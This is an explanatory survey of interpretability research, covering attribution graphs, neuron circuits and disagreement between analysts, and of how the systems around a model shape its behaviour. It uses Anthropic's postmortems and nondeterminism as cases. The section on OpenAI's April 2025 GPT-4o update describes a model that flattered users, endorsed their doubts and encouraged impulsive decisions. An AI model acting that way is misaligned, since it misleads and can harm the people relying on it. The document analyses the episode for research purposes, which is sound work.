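where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. With the attention patterns and scaling fixed, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph is therefore the kind of additive list that interactions normally rule out. It gets around them by fixing most of what the contributions depend on, so it is valid only for one prompt. On another prompt the attention patterns, the errors and the active features would all be different.

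The patched model gives the same output as the original only because the error nodes make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input. A better test is to change a feature and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of removing it. One layer after a change, the patched and original models had moved in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

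Redundancy also complicates these tests. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), ablating a single cross-layer feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect when ablated.

### How much do the graphs cover?

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the prompt's tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output, and excludes influence that starts at an error node. Small gaps multiply along a path, so if a tenth of each node's input comes from errors, only about 66% of the influence is left after four steps.

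Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B-Base, which has eight billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides free software tested on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Source | Model | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
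| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | – | – |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.1% | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 20–30% | About 0.8 | 0.95 |

The groups used different prompts and numbers of features, and the two scores for the 18-layer model come from one representative graph, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. Averages can also hide large errors in particular layers. In Qwen3, the error was a few per cent in some early layers but about 40% in the worst middle layers, where models tend to represent more abstract concepts.

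Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a person who studies the graph learns why the model gave its answer for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. None of the other numbers measures this. The estimate is subjective and comes from the people who built the tool, but it is probably the most useful figure here.

The failures have several causes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph omits the reasons for them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because that word appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Unusual prompts cause another problem. When somebody disguised a request for malicious software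 with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to them. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

Feature names can mislead as well, because a feature's role depends on what it connects to, which is hard to tell from what activates it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains a preliminary report on two features that both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Inhibiting one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature concerned numerical colour codes. When the question was about the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code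 for blue. The researchers then asked a language model to pick the feature that mattered from each of ten groups of similar-looking features. With only the texts that activated each feature, its average score was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding information about the features' output words and later connections improved the score to 0.355.

Cross-layer transcoders carry a subtler risk. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder's training could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, giving the right output but the wrong explanation. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar when a smaller relative of Haiku completed an analogy about Copenhagen. Single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer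 version collapsed into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes.

Attempts to replicate circuit tracing have had encouraging but mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model has to choose a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting date and suppress those before it. The features found by circuit tracing also favoured large numbers, and some were easy to interpret. But the most influential feature promoted much the same years whatever the starting date, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire's researchers suspect the mismatch may come from looking at the feature in isolation, since several features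 normally act together.

### Are neurons readable after all?

All of this effort assumes that neurons are the wrong units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Earlier comparisons often used the output of an MLP layer, which already mixes the neurons together. They used the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits (the sets of parts that produce a behaviour) about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution.

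Researchers tested whether a small set of neurons could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". When they left about 200 neurons working as usual and set all the others to their average values, the model favored the correct verb almost as strongly as before. Sparse autoencoder features did no better. Using neurons also removes the need for error nodes, because neurons are parts of the original model and not an approximation of it.

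In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argue that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. In 13 publicly available transcoders, they looked for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, such features generally accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In the Gemma 3 family, the share rose from 58% in the one-billion-parameter model to 83% in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. When they trained the same transcoder from two random starting points, the features that appeared both times were mostly these copies of neurons.

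They also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small correction to the result. This method reproduced the model's next-token predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on those predictions.

Their evidence also shows the limits of the argument. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but noticeably harder at weaker levels, where they responded to several unrelated things. In early layers, few transcoder features matched neurons. Neurons were also poor at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase for 76% of 1,500 phrases, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three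 neurons that each had other meanings. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons to represent "red" more cleanly.

So superposition seems to be a smaller obstacle in late layers than many researchers had assumed, and a real one elsewhere. Readable neurons would solve only part of the problem. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and its connections differ from one input to the next.

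### How a model got from Dallas to Austin

The best-known success is a trace of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". This seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model might instead have memorised a similar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph and sorted its features into groups with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features promoted the Texas features, which combined with the "capital" features to promote "Austin". They then tested this route in the real model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model name things that weren't capitals.

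In the most convincing test, the researchers used the same question about Oakland to identify a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

Arora and colleagues analyzed neurons in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found much the same route. Their automatic method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like those in Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually changed the answer from the capital to the state.

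Two research groups reached the same account using different models and different units, which makes it hard to dismiss as an artefact of one tool. The account still covers only part of how either model answers. Haiku also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so "it worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is true but incomplete. The graph took the attention patterns as given, so it did not explain why the model brought information about Dallas and about capitals together at the end of the sentence. In Llama, the simplified circuit omitted 234 of the 257 selected neurons. It also omitted all the neurons whose contributions fell below the cut-off and 12 that the researchers had excluded by hand. Adjusting one of the six neuron groups, labelled "state", did not change the model's top answer, so the evidence for its place in the chain comes only from attribution scores and labels.

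## Do two analysts find the same explanation of the same behaviour?

The two research groups that traced the Dallas question reached the same explanation, but researchers studying the same behaviour don't always agree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers with conflicting explanations of how networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.

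Two analysts can both be right even if one describes a network neuron by neuron and the other layer by layer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore fix the standards before asking whether an explanation is unique. The analysts have to explain the same behaviour, simplify the network in the same way, and apply the same tests. An explanation is unique, or *identifiable*, if no other explanation passes those tests. Two explanations that pass are in conflict if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

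### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues applied this definition to networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and then ruling out the case where both are. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same outputs, so only evidence from inside the network could show which one it uses.

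They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted a reading only if it was consistent with the neuron's activations on all the test inputs. The average circuit had about 536 acceptable readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. The neurons' behaviour had to match the algorithm even when the researchers overwrote their activations with values from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

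Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, possibly because they had less spare capacity.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. But if two different algorithms both fit the same network perfectly, the disagreement is real, and repeating the same tests won't resolve it.

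Language models are far too large for this kind of search, but researchers can still look for counterexamples. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the name-completion task ("Mary and John went to the store…"), with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

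Chen and colleagues think all these circuits are active when the model runs normally, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the circuits work. The search adjusts which of some 32,000 connections to keep until the circuit performs well, so it may partly build a working circuit from the available parts instead of finding one the model uses.

### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

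Interpretability researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, the research company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether different neurons would have the same effect.

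Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with the values they take when the model answers only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step ("Simba" in this example). Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

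| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Of these, questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Variation explained by adding up single-neuron effects | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Pairs of neurons that clearly interact | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

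Two analysts could therefore each run a sound experiment on the same question about the same model and publish lists with no neurons in common.

The last two rows of the table suggest that interactions are not responsible for the rival explanations. Most of the effects added up, although subsets did about a fifth less than the sum of their neurons' separate effects. Rival explanations can arise even when effects only add. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" to "Simba" by 3.5 points, and each of 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 1 point, whatever the others do. Any four of them will flip the answer and no fewer will, so 495 different sets of four work, and the 12 neurons can be divided into three separate sets that each work alone. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. If the contributions of connections roughly add up, a large model has so many possible circuits that some very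 different ones must reach nearly the same total.

So finding several explanations is poor evidence that interactions cause opacity. Many small contributions can also produce several explanations, which fits the rival account based on size. In the example with 12 neurons, two analysts would agree completely if they reported all 12 contributions. They disagree only because each presents a shortened list as the explanation. Interactions do reappear if the output is the answer itself rather than the model's lead, since the fourth neuron then matters only when three others have already contributed.

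Yavuz's method may also have missed some interactions. It favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could overlook neurons that matter only in combination. Rounding errors in the scores for "Scar" and "Simba", two of the main inputs to the measurements, could also hide small interactions. Rival subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 questions where the answer's lead was below 4 points and 4 of the 13 where it was larger, but chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

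In a separate experiment, a smaller Qwen model chose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct option's lead over the other by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions, so an analyst might conclude that they store the model's information about capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every country, so they probably carried no information about which capital was correct. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needs for any of these questions. An analyst who zeroed the neurons would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who swapped in other values.

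### Seven choices behind one statement

How to remove a part is only one of the choices an analyst has to make. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already warned that researchers who studied name completion with another method might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter when the result is a statement that a company might file under the EU's documentation rules for high-risk AI systems. Mahale searched for name-completion circuits in GPT-2 small with an existing software library, and varied seven things:

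- the objective that the search uses to score connections (seven options)
- what replaces the signal from a removed connection (seven)
- which altered prompts supply the replacement signals, where the method needs them (four)
- the metric for judging a circuit (four)
- the threshold a circuit has to meet, which determines its size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of prompts (five)

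Every option came from published work. One of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine possible statements about which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late) and how widely it was spread across the model (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The *flip rate* is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree about what to file:

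$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \sum_{s} \frac{k_s}{m}\cdot\frac{k_s - 1}{m - 1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of analyses and $k_s$ is the number that lead to statement $s$. Suppose ten analyses produce one statement five times, another three times and a third twice. Of the 90 ordered pairs, 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 69%. The *modal share* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement, here 50%. Mahale proposes filing a statement only if its modal share is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated level of disagreement. Even the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, requires a modal share of at least 80%.

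For GPT-2, the most common statement, with a share of 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to early layers. The next most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. The table shows how often pairs of analyses disagreed, and how much less they disagree when analysts have to use the same setting.

| What the analysts have to share | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| No settings | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
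| The wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| The search objective | 70.2% |
| What replaces a removed signal | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| No settings, but the statement leaves out size | 57.3% |
| The size of the circuit, and the statement leaves out size | 27.1% |

The last figure overstates agreement for circuits small enough that a person might hope to understand them. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, probably because a circuit that large includes almost every part of the model. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

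Still, the searches produced more consistent circuits than chance would. Mahale also generated random circuits, and among circuits of equal size, 42.3% of random pairs disagreed, compared with 27.5% of pairs from the searches. Without this control for size, random pairs disagreed less often than pairs from the searches (67.7% against 73.2%), but only because large random circuits all lead to the same statement.

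The 73.2% figure gives every combination of settings equal weight, but real analysts tend to copy settings from each other, so it is not the chance that two of them will disagree. Mahale also had to discard 52.3% of all combinations because no circuit met the threshold, which distorted the mix. The discarded share was 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well a circuit works alone, and 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance suffers without the circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied more than half of the surviving circuits instead of the planned quarter.

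The quality of the circuits is a bigger problem. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A careful analyst would probably reject such a circuit. The 73.2% therefore partly reflects how easily bad explanations pass current standards. That is also a reason not to file them, but a different one from good explanations contradicting each other.

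The experiment covers a single task in GPT-2 small. A larger model has more places where analysts could locate a behaviour, but it might also lead them to agree more, and Mahale doesn't predict which. Mahale plans to replicate the experiment on Pythia-160m.

### Could the circuits be equivalent?

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, using rare words in some searches and common words in others. Depending on the model, circuits for different groups of words shared 37–76% of their combined connections. Repeated searches with the same group of words gave only slightly more overlap.

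These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words helped with the other groups 81–97% as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for most of the groups worked practically as well as a full circuit. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to answer in two ways, by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table. The circuits for copying and recall shared only 21% of their connections, and connections specific to one did not help with the other.

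Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because they succeed on different examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This isn't surprising for the smallest circuits, since guesses would also have a kappa near zero. The better evidence is that kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the circuits were about 95% accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78–93% for their larger models, but without correcting for chance. Two circuits that are each right 92% of the time would agree on about 85% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so this figure is weak evidence, and their argument depends on the other tests.

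The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but mostly kept the search method and its settings the same, while Mahale changed the settings. One careful procedure may well keep finding versions of the same mechanism, even if different procedures do not.

Treating circuits as equivalent would also justify only some statements about the model. If several circuits copy a word from earlier in the prompt, analysts can agree that the model copies it, but not that the copying happens in the early layers if it happens in the late layers of an equally good circuit. A useful statement would include only what the circuits have in common. For the copying task, this included attention heads that find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what came next.

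Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, then compare the activations. If the models use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other's variants as closely as its own. On name completion, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The test requires knowing beforehand which parts lie outside the circuit, so it can't settle a dispute about the circuit itself.

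### What standardisation could fix

Some of the disagreement is measurement error, which better methods can reduce. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improved the way a popular search method scores connections. With the new scoring, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. A common metric and a fixed circuit size would remove much of the disagreement that Mahale found.

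The metric affects the statements most, but Mahale found that the method of replacing removed signals and the choice of altered prompts together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit *size*. A standards body that relied only on the size result might fix those two settings and leave the statements nearly as inconsistent as before.

A standard can also produce agreement by hiding a real difference. Wu and colleagues found different circuits when they rephrased prompts for the same task, because the model itself used different connections. In GPT-2 small, the prompts for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. If a standard prescribed one wording, every analyst might find the same circuit and miss the other. Current search methods make this more likely because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points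 out, they can return only one circuit for each task.

Describing circuits more coarsely has a similar drawback. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked at whole model components instead of single connections, and found that much of the circuit for one example recurs in other examples of the same task. But the circuits for different tasks also overlapped a lot, because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so analysts could agree on such a circuit without learning much about the task.

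Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change an answer can use any of Yavuz's subsets that works, and needn't care that there are others. A company that tells a regulator why its model behaves as it does is making a stronger claim. Mahale's protocol would require the company to list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis with all of them, and report the modal share and the number of failed runs. The regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. But the company could raise its modal share by leaving out settings that produce other explanations, so someone independent would have to check the list.

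## Why does the same model behave differently in a different system?

The software around a model determines what the model receives and what happens to its answer, so a company that could fully explain its model would still have explained only part of its product. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained that Claude had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes these problems to three changes in the surrounding software. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

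### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant, "Can I carry over my unused leave?" The question might pass through these components before the assistant answers.

| Component | What it does | What this changes further on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds the instruction "Answer briefly, following company policy" | The model leaves out exceptions it might otherwise mention |
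| Memory | Adds a note from an old conversation that the employee works in Dublin | The search looks for Irish rules |
| Search tool | Adds two policy pages, one of them out of date | The model receives rules that contradict each other |
| Router | Picks a small, cheap model because the question is short | The model is less likely to notice the contradiction |
| Database tool | Reports, at the model's request, that the employee has five days left | The model runs again on a longer text |
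| Filter | Deletes the number of days because it looks like personal data | The employee gets an answer without the figure it depends on |

If the assistant states the wrong rule, no single component may be at fault. The old page would have caused no error if the router had picked a model that noticed its date, and the small model would have answered correctly if the search had found only the current page. The employee sees only the question and the answer, and may not know which model was used. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that ChatGPT switched some subscribers to a smaller model without notice after 160 messages in three hours.

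A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools along the way. At each step, the surrounding software usually sends the model the entire conversation, including the system prompt, earlier reasoning and tool outputs. An early mistake therefore stays in the input to every later step unless something removes it.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this software matters by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but did not solve significantly more tasks, though with only 50 tasks the study could easily have missed a small gain. Quality fell most often after changes to the code that connects to the model or decides which parts of the conversation to keep. Every drop the paper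 documents in detail followed a change that had passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the code works, not how a model behaves when it receives slightly different text.

The effect of one component can also depend on the setting of another. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a task in which models had to write a missing piece of a program. They did better writing it directly than working through agent software with a limit of ten steps. With a limit of 75 steps, a model trained for that software did as well with it as without it. Whether the software hurts this model's performance therefore depends on the step limit.

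### The same prompt, with randomness switched off

Software normally draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, because of how computers round numbers, commercial services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

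Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 1,230 and four 4s. If the computer adds from left to right, each 4 brings the total to 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 16, and the total of 1,246 rounds to 1,250. A token with a score of 1,240 would beat this one in the first case but not the second. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change which token scores higher when two scores are nearly equal.

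The order depends on how many other people are using the service. A server processes many requests in a batch, on a chip with many cores. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum. With a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and adds the partial results, which changes the grouping, as in the example with the 4s.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the forward pass of a typical language model contains no sums that depend on which parallel core finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same chip gave identical results. The unpredictable order in which cores finish, which engineers often blame, therefore doesn't explain why such a model's outputs vary. A server that received an identical set of requests would also give the same outputs,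 but no user controls what other users send.

So the variation requires both rounding and changing load. The load wouldn't matter if the arithmetic were exact, and rounding would come out the same way every time with a constant batch size. This is an interaction in the strict sense, and one of the factors is other people's traffic, which few people would list among the causes of an answer.

To measure the variation, the company sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A difference like this can change the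 rest of the answer.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a smaller test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55, and an improved version took 42. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34%. An investigator can easily accept that delay for a few disputed answers, but a company serving millions of people has good reason not to accept it on every request.

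Rounding can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One piece of software usually generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two round differently. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made the two match exactly.

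This fix makes the answers identical, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers "Queens". It does make experiments on a system easier to interpret. Without it, someone who removes a page from the search results and gets a different answer can't attribute the difference to that page, because the answer might have changed anyway.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more likely to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation.

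OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

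The story is plausible, but it doesn't require an interaction during training. Suppose the main signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 towards flattery. The candid answer leads by 0.6 with one change and by 0.2 with two, but trails by 0.2 with all three. The effects simply add up, yet a developer who tested each change alone and looked only at which answer won would have seen the candid answer win every time. To distinguish this from a true interaction, OpenAI would have had to train eight models, one for every combination of the three changes, and measure sycophancy in each. OpenAI reported no such comparison and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part".

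The combination doesn't explain why OpenAI released the model, either. The company also tested the combined model, and the results looked good. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The missing test was at least as important a cause as the interaction, because a single change that caused the same fault would probably have got through as well.

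The repair is better evidence that components outside the model affect its behavior. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while the model's parameters stayed the same. Restoring the old version of the model took about another 24 hours. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

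### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a clear case of components interacting. Users had been complaining about Claude's answers since early August, and engineers eventually found three separate faults in the software and hardware that serve the models.

| Fault | Began | Models | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Poorer answers |
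| A misconfiguration corrupted the output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | August 25 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared |

At first the routing fault sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine load-balancing change that sent more traffic to those servers, and in the worst hour the share reached 16%. The router also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with a change that looked harmless.

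The history of the compiler bug begins in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch itself and removed the workaround, which now seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

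The approximate method and the removal of the workaround caused the bug only in combination. The method had been in use while the workaround was in place, and removing the workaround would have been safe with an exact method, which Anthropic later adopted. An engineer who reviewed the August change in isolation would have seen a correct repair. The bug was also hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

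Anthropic's tests were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints together looked like random variation.

In this case, interactions among only a handful of components confused expert engineers with full access for weeks, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain why systems are opaque. The engineers did find the causes. They could read the code, write a short program that triggered the compiler bug, and change one thing at a time, but these methods work much less well on a model's parameters. They never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, however, and removed the new code there as a precaution.

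### Later investigations

Something similar happened with Claude Code in 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On March 26, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every turn after that, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt line limiting the length of answers. Each change affected different users at different times, and the result again looked like a vague general decline.

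Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect on a broader set of tests. On one test, the line about length caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The method worked here, but like removing training documents one at a time, it can miss lines that duplicate each other. Anthropic says the line hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt.

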